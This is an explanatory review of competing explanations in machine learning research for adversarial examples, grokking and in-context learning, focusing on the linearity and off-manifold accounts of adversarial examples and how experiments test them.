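# How machine learning research decides between rival explanations: adversarial examples, grokking and in-context learning

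## The three phenomena and what their explanations claim

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters or weights, which a computer tunes on examples until the function does a task well. Engineers specify how the tuning works but not what the finished network computes, and its behaviour often surprises them. Researchers usually propose several explanations for the same surprise, and three phenomena have drawn especially many. An adversarial example is an input changed so slightly that a person sees no relevant difference, yet the model's answer changes. In grokking, a network starts to perform well on test data long after it has fitted its training data. In in-context learning, a trained model performs a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its parameters.

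All three phenomena involve the same basic machinery. A classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes. It computes a score for each class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. The loss measures how wrong the output is. The most common loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct class, so it approaches zero as that probability approaches one. The gradient of the loss gives the rate at which the loss changes as each parameter increases. Gradient descent repeatedly computes the gradient and moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Researchers train a network on one set of examples, the training data, and measure its performance on a separate set, the test data. A network has memorized if it does well only on the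 training data, and generalized if it does well on both.

### Adversarial examples

The standard illustration comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014). They took a photograph of a panda that the image classifier GoogLeNet recognized and shifted its colour values up or down by 0.007. GoogLeNet labelled the result a gibbon. That shift corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, so the two pictures look the same to a person.

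The shift works because of its direction. An attacker leaves the parameters alone and takes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives, for each colour value, whether raising it would make the classifier more wrong or less. Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method then moves every value by the same small amount in the harmful direction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

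Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the parameters and L the loss. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the attack may make to the image, measured here by the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single value. Another common norm, ℓ2, measures the straight-line distance between the original and altered images.

One step is a crude search, because the gradient changes as the image moves. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, relied instead on projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps. PGD starts from a random point within the budget and moves each value by a step α in the direction that raises the loss. If a value has strayed further than ε from the original, PGD pulls it back to the limit. Then it recomputes the gradient and goes again:

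xₜ₊₁ = Π[xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y))]

The symbol Π stands for the pulling back, or projection. PGD can prove that a classifier is vulnerable but not that it is safe. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that isolated, far more damaging perturbations might exist that the search misses even after many random restarts. Engineers also use the attack to defend models. In adversarial training, they train a model on attacked inputs with their correct labels.

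A good explanation also has to account for why adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an attack made for one model also fools another, separately trained model. In *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, Serban, Poll and Visser (2020) sorted the proposed causes under eight headings and concluded that no hypothesis was universally accepted.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples arise because networks respond to their input almost linearly, so many tiny changes that push the output in the same direction add up to a large change. Other researchers propose an off-manifold account, which starts from the idea that natural data lie in a low-dimensional part of input space called the data manifold. On this account, an attack pushes the image off the manifold, to places where the classifier had no training examples.

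Another proposal attributes adversarial examples to the dataset. A feature, in this usage, is a property of the input that a model computes and uses. A non-robust feature is a pattern that predicts the label on ordinary data but that a small perturbation can reverse. On this account, a classifier trained only for accuracy will use non-robust features, which an attacker can then flip. The superposition account attributes adversarial examples to how the network stores features. Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, by giving them directions that are not at right angles. Because these directions overlap, one feature can activate another when it shouldn't, and an attack exploits this interference.

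### Grokking

Addition modulo 113 wraps around at 113, so 100 plus 20 gives 7 (120 minus 113). There are 113 × 113, or 12,769, pairs of numbers to add. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer (the type of network behind current language models) on 30% of these pairs and tested it on the rest. Each number entered the network as a separate symbol, so the input didn't include the order of the numbers, such as that 5 is next to 6. The network soon answered every training pair correctly but did badly on the others. Its test accuracy stayed low for about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data, and then climbed to nearly 100%.

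Power, Burda and colleagues discovered and named the effect in *Grokking* (2022). In their best-known run, on division modulo 97, the network fitted its training equations in under a thousand optimization steps but took close to a million to solve the equations it had not seen. Nanda and colleagues trained with weight decay, which steadily shrinks the parameters, but Power and colleagues did not use it in their division run.

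Most explanations of the delay refer to the weight norm, the overall size of a network's parameters, usually calculated as the square root of the sum of their squares. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) argued in *Omnigrok* that the weight norm causes the delay. In their account, solutions that generalize cluster around a particular norm, and a network with larger weights memorizes quickly but its weights then take a long time to shrink to that norm.

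Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) proposed the circuit efficiency explanation in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*. A circuit is a part of a network said to carry out an identifiable computation. In their account, one circuit memorizes and another generalizes. The generalizing circuit takes longer to learn but produces larger logits with the same weight norm, so weight decay gradually shifts the network over to it.

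*Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) attributes the delay to late feature learning. A "lazy" network fits the training data using the features from its random initialization, much as a linear model would. It generalizes only once it enters the "rich" regime and changes those features.

According to the most recent of the four accounts, *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025), a network that has fitted its training data can keep lowering the loss just by scaling up its logits. This delays generalization and changes none of the network's answers. Eventually the logits grow so large that rounding errors in the softmax reduce the gradient to zero, and learning stops.

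### In-context learning

A language model given the lines "hot: cold", "tall: short" and "early:" will probably continue with "late", even though nobody told it to supply opposites. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's model GPT-3, the researchers put as many such demonstrations into the prompt as would fit, typically 10 to 100, and made no gradient updates. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) contrasts in-context learning with in-weights learning, where training changes the parameters. It also counts a wider range of abilities as in-context learning, so an explanation of learning from demonstrations may not apply to everything the term covers.

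To follow the proposed explanations, one needs to know what an attention head does. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each position in the text. An attention head moves information between positions. At each position, it computes a query, compares it with a key from every position it can draw on, and turns the matches into weights that add up to one. It then brings in a weighted mixture of the vectors at those positions. Each layer has several heads working in parallel, and they add their results to the running vector at each position. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives this additive structure as a main reason why transformers suit part-by-part analysis.

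Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022) argued in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* that a form of gradient descent occurs within a forward pass, which is one run of the network from prompt to output with the parameters fixed. As the model processes the demonstrations, attention acts like a small update to the weights, so the model in effect finetunes itself (trains further on the task) without any parameter changing. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) proposed in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* that the model infers which hidden concept from its training data the demonstrations share, and uses that concept to make its prediction. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, credits them with the first Bayesian interpretation of in-context learning and describes several later versions.

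The remaining two accounts identify specific parts of the model's computation. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies whatever came after it. If a text contains A followed by B, the head leads the model to predict B when A appears again. In the other account, a few attention heads condense the demonstrations into a single function vector, which represents the task, such as giving a word's opposite. Later layers then apply it to the new word.

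### When two explanations compete

Some of these twelve accounts answer different questions, so they are not all direct rivals. Xie and colleagues asked why in-context learning emerges from ordinary training text, and their answer depends on documents staying coherent over long stretches. Dai and colleagues asked what form the computation takes inside the attention layers. Both could be right, because a model might approximate Bayesian inference through something close to gradient steps. For grokking, Prieto and colleagues presented their account partly as a supplement to the lazy-to-rich one. In their view, the lazy-to-rich account doesn't explain why these tasks make networks lazy in the first place, or why deeper networks and those trained with cross-entropy so often need weight decay to get out of that state.

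Accounts can also describe the same phenomenon at different levels. The non-robust features account is about the data, the off-manifold account is about the geometry of the input space, and the superposition account is about how the weights encode information. The word "feature" also changes meaning between levels. Barez and colleagues use it for a structure in the network's internal activations that predicts a concept and causally influences its expression, which differs from a pattern in an image. But a network could store a non-robust pattern from the images in overlapping directions.

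Serban and colleagues reconciled another pair of supposedly rival explanations in this way. Critics of the linearity account had proposed that adversarial examples arise where the boundary between two classes runs close to the data manifold at a slight tilt. Serban and colleagues replied that linear effects might push an image across that boundary.

Explanations also differ in the kind of cause they name. A sufficient cause can produce the effect by itself, while a necessary cause is one without which the effect does not occur. Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that linear behaviour in high-dimensional spaces is "sufficient to cause adversarial examples", and in their abstract they also called it the primary cause. These claims differ because a sufficient cause can coexist with any number of others, whereas calling it primary requires evidence about what goes wrong in the networks people actually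 train. Causes may also produce an effect only in combination. In *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2020) considered whether linearity and the rule that class probabilities must add up to one might together explain the loss of accuracy, even if each is too weak to explain it alone.

Two explanations compete in the strict sense only when they answer the same question about the same network and cannot both be true. Researchers can disagree in this way about whether an attacked image lies on the data manifold, provided they mean the same thing by "manifold". They can also disagree in this way about whether weight decay causes the delay in a particular training run.

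### Testing a proposed cause

Weight norm and grokking are correlated in many experiments, but according to *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025), the causal relationship between them "remains unclear". Correlation alone does little to settle such questions, so researchers have turned to more targeted tests.

Researchers test whether a cause is sufficient by building a system that contains it and as little else as possible, then checking whether the effect appears. Varma and colleagues did this for circuit efficiency with two fixed lookup tables, one that generalizes and one that memorizes, and let gradient descent adjust only the strength of each. Such a model can show that the ingredients are sufficient, but not that real networks contain them. Varma and colleagues offered theirs as a check on the ingredients, not as a quantitative model of grokking in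 practice.

To test whether a cause is necessary, researchers do the opposite and remove it, then check whether the effect still occurs. One clean counterexample is enough to refute necessity. If a network groks without weight decay, then weight decay is not necessary for grokking, whatever its effect in other runs. That result would not refute the claim by Varma and colleagues that their conditions are sufficient, because their claim allows for networks that grok in some other way.

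The same logic applies to parts of a network. Barez and colleagues call a component necessary if the behaviour disappears when a researcher removes it, and sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. Researchers test for necessity by ablation, disabling a component to see what the network can no longer do. If the behaviour survives, the result is ambiguous, because another component may have taken over the function. The usual test for sufficiency is patching. Researchers run the model on an input that lacks the relevant information, insert the component's activation from a run that had it, and check whether the behaviour returns. A successful patch does not show sufficiency under this definition, because the rest of the network is still active.

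Researchers can vary some causes gradually. Kumar and colleagues multiply a network's output by a factor α. A large α keeps the network lazy for longer, so if laziness causes the delay, the delay should grow with α and vanish when α is small. Such a graded response is harder to dismiss as coincidence than a single difference between runs with and without the cause. But changing one setting can change two possible causes at once. Liu and colleagues vary the weight norm at the start of training, and Kumar and colleagues argue that larger initial weights also make a network lazier. If so, both accounts predict a longer delay, and the experiment cannot separate them.

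Prediction guards against fitting an explanation to facts already known. Varma and colleagues reasoned that memorizing becomes more efficient as the number of training examples falls. They therefore predicted that a network that has already grokked would return to memorizing if its training continued on a small enough dataset. As far as they knew, nobody had reported this behaviour. How much a correct prediction favours one explanation over a rival depends on what the rival predicts for the same experiment, which someone has to work out.

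## Arguments from simple mathematical models: the linearity explanation of adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) discovered adversarial examples and gave the first explanation of them in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They used a slow numerical optimizer to look for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give a chosen wrong answer, and they found a tiny one for every image they tried. On MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale handwritten digits, changes of about 0.06 per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1) fooled a network on every digit. Random noise about sixteen times larger made the digits hardly readable to a person, but the network still labelled half of them correctly.

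Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples sit in low-probability "pockets" of input space, too rare for random sampling to hit but present near almost every image. They compared these pockets to the rational numbers. A randomly drawn real number has zero probability of being rational, yet there are rational numbers arbitrarily close to it. *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) illustrates the comparison with a classifier that should recognize positive numbers but gets every rational number wrong. It would pass any test on random numbers, but a vanishingly small change to the input would fool it. The usual explanation for why training would produce such a strange rule was that deep networks are extremely non-linear, so their output can change sharply between neighbouring points.

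The 2013 experiments included evidence against this answer. Szegedy and colleagues had also attacked classifiers with no hidden layers, which are linear and can't contain pockets because flat boundaries separate their classes. An average change of 0.062 per pixel fooled one of these on all its training digits, compared with 0.058 for a network with two hidden layers. A year later Goodfellow and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the 2013 paper, argued the reverse, that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear.

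### How small changes add up

A linear classifier with two classes multiplies each input value xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adds up the results. The sign of the total score decides the class. An attacker who may change each value by at most ε does best to raise the values with positive weights and lower those with negative weights, which gives the perturbation η = ε · sign(w). The score then moves by

w · η = ε · Σ|wᵢ| = ε · m · n

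where n is the number of inputs and m the average size of a weight. The budget limits each value separately, so ε stays the same however many inputs there are, while the shift in the score grows with n.

A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If every weight is 0.05 or −0.05 and ε is 8/255, a common budget for images of this size, each change moves the score by only 0.0016, but together they move it by about 4.8. If a logistic function (the two-class version of softmax) converts the score into a probability, that is enough to lower the probability of the correct class from 92% to 8%. Changes of the same size with random signs mostly cancel. They typically move the score by ε · √(Σwᵢ²), or about 0.09, which lowers the probability from 92% to 91%.

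The attack is therefore √3,072, or about 55, times as strong as random noise of the same size. This explains the contrast that had puzzled Szegedy and colleagues and doesn't require any pockets.

### What the fast gradient sign method showed

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that researchers build deep networks to be nearly linear because this makes them easier to train. The most common unit, the ReLU, for example, outputs zero for a negative input and passes a positive one through unchanged. If the loss is close to linear around an image, its gradient takes the place of the weight vector w, and the best attack is the fast gradient sign method. This method finds the worst possible change exactly on a linear two-class model, but on a deep network it works only to the extent that the gradient at the original image predicts how the loss changes nearby.

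With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, the method raised the error rate of a linear softmax classifier to 99.9%. A maxout network, a deep network made of piecewise linear units, misclassified 89.4% of the attacked digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. A change of 0.25 is easy to see, but Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that MNIST pixels are essentially ink or no ink and that people read the altered digits without difficulty. They wrote that the success of an attack that needs so little computation "serves as evidence in favor of our interpretation".

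They also tracked the maxout network's class scores as they increased ε along the attack direction. The scores were nearly piecewise linear in ε, and the network kept misclassifying the input over a wide range of values, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial examples lie in small, isolated pockets. The result also suggested why adversarial examples transfer between models. If the direction matters more than the exact point, and separately trained models learn similar weights, then an attack on one model should often work on another.

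To test this, Goodfellow and colleagues took digits that fooled the maxout network and gave them to the linear softmax classifier and to a radial basis function network, which is confident only near particular points in input space. When the linear classifier also got a digit wrong, it chose the same wrong class as the maxout network 84.6% of the time. The radial basis function network did so 54.3% of the time. They concluded that linear behaviour is a major cause of transfer, though not the only one.

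These results are good evidence that a linear approximation is accurate enough to attack with. They are weaker evidence for the inference that linearity causes the vulnerability. The fast gradient sign method succeeds whenever the boundary between classes is close to the image and the gradient points roughly towards it, regardless of why the boundary is there. Its success therefore counts against the idea that adversarial examples lie in small pockets, but it fits many other explanations.

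Other results suggested that the linear approximation has limits. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained the maxout network on attacked digits, its error rate under the one-step attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues later showed that networks trained this way can still be fooled by attacks that take many steps. If a network were linear throughout the range of allowed perturbations, one step would already find the worst perturbation, and extra steps would not make the attack stronger.

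### Linear classifiers that resist attack

Tanay and Griffin objected to the derivation itself. The attacker's shift grows with the number of inputs, but so does the score that the attacker has to overcome. They trained one linear support vector machine (a linear classifier that maximizes the gap between classes) to tell 3s from 7s in 28 × 28 images, and another to do the same with those images enlarged to 200 × 200. Both misclassified 2.7% of test digits. Fooling them on 99% took an ℓ2 change of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. This is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, even though the large images have over fifty times as many pixels.

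This experiment refutes the idea that more inputs are enough to make a classifier more vulnerable. It doesn't show what happens with more detailed images, because enlarging an image adds almost no information. The factor of 55 in the worked example still holds, because it compares an attack with noise rather than with the score. High dimension can therefore explain why random noise is so harmless, but not why the boundary is so close.

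Tanay and Griffin then built a linear problem with no adversarial examples. Each image had 100 × 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half. The right half was black in one class and white in the other. A support vector machine trained on these images gave no weight to the left half and equal weight to every pixel in the right half. An attacker who follows the gradient has to turn the black half grey to reach the boundary, and by then a person would also hesitate between the classes. As in the derivation, the 5,000 equal weights add up to a large shift in the output, but they also put the classes far apart, so the attacker still has to change every pixel on the right by 0.5. Linear behaviour in a high-dimensional space is therefore not enough to cause adversarial examples, contrary to what Goodfellow and colleagues had written.

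Tanay and Griffin's own explanation, boundary tilting, is about where the boundary lies. Suppose that two classes differ in one coordinate, which is −1 for one class and +1 for the other, and that a second coordinate is 0 in all the data. A classifier that uses only the first coordinate is hard to attack, since the attacker has to change that coordinate by 1. Adding 100 times the second coordinate to the score leaves all the data correctly classified, but a change of 0.01 in the second coordinate now takes any data point to the boundary. The boundary has tilted along a direction in which the data don't vary, so test accuracy stays the same. Tilting still has little effect on accuracy if the data vary slightly in that direction. Tanay and Griffin calculated that when the variance was a million times smaller along the tilting direction, rotating the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changed the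 label of only 0.2% of points.

They measured the tilt as the angle between the classifier's weight vector and the line joining the average images of the two classes. Attacks are weakest at zero degrees, and near 90 degrees tiny changes are enough to fool the classifier. Overfitting controlled the angle. After they replaced 5% of the images in the black-and-white problem with pure noise, a support vector machine that tolerated some training errors had an angle of about 3 degrees, while one that had to fit every training image reached 87 degrees. The changes that fooled the second machine were barely visible and looked like random noise, much like those that fool GoogLeNet.

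The same happened with the 3s and 7s. As Tanay and Griffin weakened the regularization (the penalty that discourages overfitting), the angle rose from about 4 to 83 degrees. All of these classifiers are exactly linear, so linearity cannot explain why some are far more vulnerable than others. This argument seems to deserve more weight than the one about image size, because here the vulnerability changes while the supposed cause stays fixed.

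Tanay and Griffin only conjectured that deep networks suffer from a non-linear version of tilting, and transfer is some evidence against that conjecture. Szegedy and colleagues had trained networks on separate halves of MNIST. Perturbations made for one network, enlarged to 0.1 per pixel, caused a network trained on the other half to misclassify 43% of test digits, against about 3% for random noise of that size. If the perturbations exploited overfitting to the accidents of one half, they should not have transferred so well. But the directions in which the images vary little are the same in both halves, so the two networks' boundaries might tilt in similar ways.

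### Measuring how linear a network is

None of this work measured linearity in a deep network. Li and colleagues tried to vary it by training MNIST classifiers with different amounts of weight decay and attacking them with the fast gradient sign method. The accuracy curves crossed repeatedly as the attack grew stronger, so the results did not tie the loss of accuracy to linearity. The confidence curves separated clearly, and Li and colleagues concluded that linearity is related to high confidence in wrong answers. That conclusion is doubtful too, because weight decay shrinks the weights, and a network with small weights can be just as linear as one with large weights.

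Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, found a way to measure exactly how linear a network is along a straight line of inputs. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, meaning that its slope changes only where a unit switches on or off. Their algorithm, ExactLine, follows the line through the network layer by layer. At each ReLU layer it calculates where each unit's input crosses zero, cuts the line at those points and passes the pieces to the next layer.

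Their small example is a network that scores loan applicants by age and income. Along the straight line from a 20-year-old earning $30,000 to a 30-year-old earning $50,000, one unit switches on at age 23.3 and another switches off at age 26.7, so the network's output along that line has three linear pieces.

Sotoudeh and Thakur applied this to the line between an image and its successfully attacked version. If the network were linear over that distance, the line would be a single piece, but it had many. For a typical image, the attack direction crossed more pieces per unit of distance than a random direction did, 1.36 times as many on MNIST and 1.78 times as many on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs. Sotoudeh and Thakur wrote in a poster on the work that the linearity assumption is wrong.

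Counting linear pieces is a very strict test of linearity, because a line with many slight bends can still be almost straight. Sotoudeh and Thakur recognized this, so they compared the gradient at the original image with the gradient on each later piece, and found an average difference of more than 250%. This result damages the linearity explanation more than the piece count does. Its defenders can reply only that the attack depends on the slope along its own direction, and that the score for the correct class can keep falling while the rest of the gradient changes a great deal.

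Results from robustly trained networks also count against the linearity explanation, which implies that networks that resist attack should be less linear. Sotoudeh and Thakur found roughly the opposite. Networks trained with DiffAI, a method that aims for provable robustness, had about a third as many linear pieces along attack directions as ordinary networks. Adversarial training with PGD also reduced the number on CIFAR-10, but slightly increased it on MNIST.

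The derivation is consistent with this, because the shift it predicts depends on the size of the weights, and a linear function that is nearly flat is hard to attack. But then the explanation depends on steep slopes near the boundary, and "too linear" misdescribes the problem. Sotoudeh and Thakur left open whether having fewer pieces makes a network robust, whether robustness reduces the number of pieces, or whether a third factor causes both.

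### What remains of the account

The strongest support for the linear argument is mathematical. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, proved a version of it for networks with random weights. For inputs of length √d, where d is the number of input values, the network's output and the length of its gradient are both around 1 with high probability, and the gradient hardly changes over distances much shorter than √d. A step of roughly constant length along the gradient can therefore flip the sign of the output. With 3,072 input values, √d is about 55, so the step is a small fraction of the input's length.

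Their proof also shows how a network can have many bends and still be nearly linear. In a ReLU network, the gradient can change abruptly over very short distances yet stay almost constant over the somewhat longer distances that matter for the attack. Bubeck and colleagues called their theorems a "theoretical confirmation" of the hypothesis of Goodfellow and colleagues. That is fair for random networks, but the 250% difference that Sotoudeh and Thakur measured in trained networks still stands.

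*Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extended the result to fully connected networks with more layers. It also distinguished the question of why adversarial examples are everywhere from the question of why a single gradient step finds them so easily. Under broad conditions, most points in a high-dimensional space lie close to any boundary that divides the space into two sizeable parts, which answers only the first question. Approximate linearity answers the second, even if it does not answer the first.

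Proofs for convolutional networks, the standard type for images, came later. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proved that they too have adversarial examples when their weights are random, but did not show how to find them. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, then proved that one gradient step finds them with at least 95% probability. Their proof assumes a fixed number of layers and smooth units, which excludes the ReLU.

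These theorems show that a network can be vulnerable to adversarial examples without being trained, and so without overfitting. But a random network has no correct answers for a perturbation to change, and training could add other causes of vulnerability or remove this one.

Recent work on trained networks treats linearity as one candidate among several. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) repeats the original claim that linearity is a primary factor, while *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists it alongside non-robust features, boundary geometry and large weights. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) wrote that there is no consensus on the mechanism, though they suspect that superposition may be the main cause. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and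 Ganguli (2026) include local linearity among the proposed mechanisms but call the geometric reasons for adversarial examples "mysterious".

Linearity also has a more modest use as something to measure. *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026) tracks the score of the correct class as a fast gradient sign attack grows stronger, and compares defences by how far the score departs from a straight line.

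## Measurements on trained classifiers: do adversarial examples lie off the data manifold?

The data manifold is the thin part of input space that natural images occupy. According to the off-manifold account, training corrects a classifier's answers only on this manifold, so nothing controls how its scores change in the many directions that lead off the manifold. If the scores change steeply in some of those directions, a tiny step is enough to change the answer. Boundary tilting is a version of this idea for linear classifiers.

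Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, argued that attacks should leave the manifold. A well-trained classifier's loss is close to zero everywhere on the manifold near an image. The loss therefore hardly changes along the manifold, so its gradient must be nearly perpendicular to the manifold. An attack that follows the gradient moves off the manifold.

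This argument gives the gradient's direction but not its size. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) proves that if the training data lie in a flat subspace, the trained network has a large gradient perpendicular to it, and that this gradient is larger when the subspace has fewer dimensions. Each training step moves the first-layer weights only along combinations of the training inputs, so the parts of the weights perpendicular to the subspace keep their random starting values. A large gradient doesn't guarantee an adversarial example, because the slope might flatten after a short distance.

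### Estimating a manifold nobody can observe

Nobody knows the exact shape of the manifold of natural images, so every measurement relies on a substitute. *Adversarial Examples* (2018), a survey, concluded that no study had yet provided enough evidence that adversarial examples lie off the manifold.

Stutz and colleagues used three substitutes. They built a dataset called FONTS by shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating the letters A to J from 1,000 typefaces by known amounts, so they knew its manifold exactly. For EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, they took the 50 nearest neighbours of an attacked image and treated the flat subspace through them as the local manifold. They also trained a generative model for each class, in which an encoder compresses an image into a short code and a decoder turns a code back into an image. They treated the images the decoder can produce as the manifold.

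The error in these estimates can be larger than the change an attack makes. Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, used an autoencoder that compressed CIFAR-10 images to 128 numbers and then reconstructed them. The average ℓ2 distance between an image and its reconstruction was 7.88, while an ordinary attack needed a change of only about 0.30. They also reported a mean squared error, which implies a smaller distance of about 0.55. By either figure, the original photographs are further from the estimated manifold than the attack moves them. Shamir and colleagues could therefore compare only directions, assuming that the true manifold near a photograph runs parallel to the estimated one.

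### Attacks that leave the manifold and attacks that stay on it

Stutz and colleagues attacked classifiers on FONTS with PGD and then searched for the point on the manifold closest to each attacked image. That point was almost always the original image, which means the perturbation pointed directly away from the manifold. They found the same on EMNIST with the nearest-neighbour estimate.

This result is weaker evidence than it appears, because random noise would also leave the manifold. In 784 dimensions, a random direction typically makes an angle of about 75 degrees with a 50-dimensional subspace. For FONTS, where the search varied only six transformation parameters, the angle is about 85 degrees.

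In their other, more informative experiment, they attacked images without leaving the manifold by changing each image's code instead of its pixels, by at most 0.3 per value, and generating the new image with the decoder. They counted the new image as adversarial if the classifier mislabeled it while the true label was still the most probable one. This definition allows changes a person can see, such as removing the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover. These attacks also succeeded, although the adversarial examples were harder to find and usually changed the image more.

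Stutz and colleagues then varied the number of training images from 250 to 40,000 and trained five networks at each size. As test error fell, on-manifold attacks succeeded less often, but ordinary attacks succeeded about as often as before. They concluded that on-manifold adversarial examples are just generalization errors, the same mistakes a test set reveals, found by deliberate search. Test error and on-manifold attack success were less closely related on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, where the decoder matched the data less well.

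Only the amount of data changed, so this is good evidence that the two kinds of attack exploit different weaknesses. Training with on-manifold examples improved test accuracy, most of all on FONTS when training images were scarce, whereas a network trained on ordinary adversarial examples needed roughly 1.5 to 2 times as much data to reach the same accuracy as one trained normally.

### The dimpled manifold model

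Shamir and colleagues proposed a mechanism by which training puts the boundary so close to the data. They pictured the data as a horizontal sheet in the middle of a cube, with red and blue clusters arranged like a chessboard. When they trained a small network on such data, the boundary lay almost flat against the sheet, passing just below the red clusters and just above the blue ones, rather than forming the vertical walls one might expect between the colours.

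According to their model, training first pulls the boundary towards the manifold, which they call clinging, and then pushes shallow dimples into the boundary until each training image is on the correct side. The network's scores also come to change steeply at right angles to the manifold, because this lets the network separate the classes with shallower dimples. An attack then only has to push an image off the manifold and through the nearby boundary, not along the manifold to the other class. This would explain why perturbations are tiny and look like noise instead of the target class. In the model, adversarial training deepens the dimples.

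Both phases are visible in the toy experiments. For a ResNet-50 (a standard image network) on CIFAR-10, Shamir and colleagues could only measure the average distance from test images to the boundary. The distance fell during the first few epochs and then fluctuated. But they noted that it was already small before training, as expected for a random boundary in a high-dimensional space. Bubeck and colleagues' theorems on random networks support this, so clinging may not be needed to explain why the boundary is close.

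They also tested whether attacks on real images are perpendicular to the manifold by dividing the length of each perturbation by the length of its component along the estimated manifold. A higher ratio means a more perpendicular attack. In a separate experiment, they compared attacks confined to the manifold with unrestricted ones.

| Dataset | Dimensions: images / estimated manifold | Ratio for a random vector | Ratio for the attack | On-manifold attack distance, relative to unrestricted |
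|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 / 16 | 7.0 | 3.7 | 3.6 times |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 / 128 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 6.2 times |
| ImageNet | 150,528 / 3,584 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 5.7 times |

The attacks were more perpendicular than a random vector only on CIFAR-10. Shamir and colleagues suggested that MNIST is an exception because even a linear classifier can solve it, but that doesn't explain the result for ImageNet, a large set of photographs.

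The distances look like stronger support than they are, because confining an attack to any small subspace makes it harder. On-manifold attacks had to go much further than unrestricted ones, while off-manifold attacks went only 1% to 3% further. But if the score were linear and its gradient pointed in a random direction, an attack confined to k of n dimensions would have to go √(n/k) times as far, which gives the same 7.0, 4.9 and 6.5 as for the random vector. It would be fairer to compare on-manifold attacks with attacks confined to a random subspace of the same size.

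These measurements support the basic off-manifold account, in which attacks leave the manifold because most directions lead off it. They don't establish the dimpled manifold model's claim that training makes a network especially sensitive in those directions.

The on-manifold perturbations did look different. One opened the loops of an 8 to turn it into a 2, and another turned the grass under a plane blue so that it resembled a ship at sea. Some of this comes from the method, because a decoder's directions tend to produce image-like changes, but that doesn't explain why the changed images resemble the target class. Shamir and colleagues associated the off-manifold directions with non-robust features and considered the two accounts complementary. They left transfer as the main open problem and hoped that the shared shape of the manifold would help explain it.

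### Measuring the region a network assigns to a class

Salvatore and colleagues studied a different set, the inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class. They call it a perceptual manifold, but "class region" avoids confusion with the data manifold. An input x belongs to the region for class c if every pixel value is between 0 and 1 and the network gives c a probability above 0.9.

To sample a region, they started from an image of uniform random noise and repeatedly changed it in the direction that raised the probability of the class, resetting any pixel that left the allowed range. They stopped as soon as the probability passed 0.9. They then estimated the dimension of the samples in two ways. The participation ratio counts the directions in which the samples vary substantially:

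d = (Σλⱼ)² / Σλⱼ²

Here λⱼ is the variance of the samples along the j-th principal direction. If the samples vary equally in three directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 3. The second estimate compares each sample's distances to its two nearest neighbours, and it gives only a lower bound when the dimension is high.

For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 94.8% test accuracy and no resistance to attack, the class regions had a participation ratio of about 3,060 out of 3,072, compared with about 10 for natural images of one class. The nearest-neighbour method gave estimates of at least 500 for the class regions and about 20 for the images. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the participation ratio exceeded 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for natural images. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, had similarly large regions, and the region for a meaningless string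 of letters was as large as the one for "a photo of a bedroom". Since volume usually grows exponentially with dimension, Salvatore and colleagues call the gap between networks and people "exponential misalignment".

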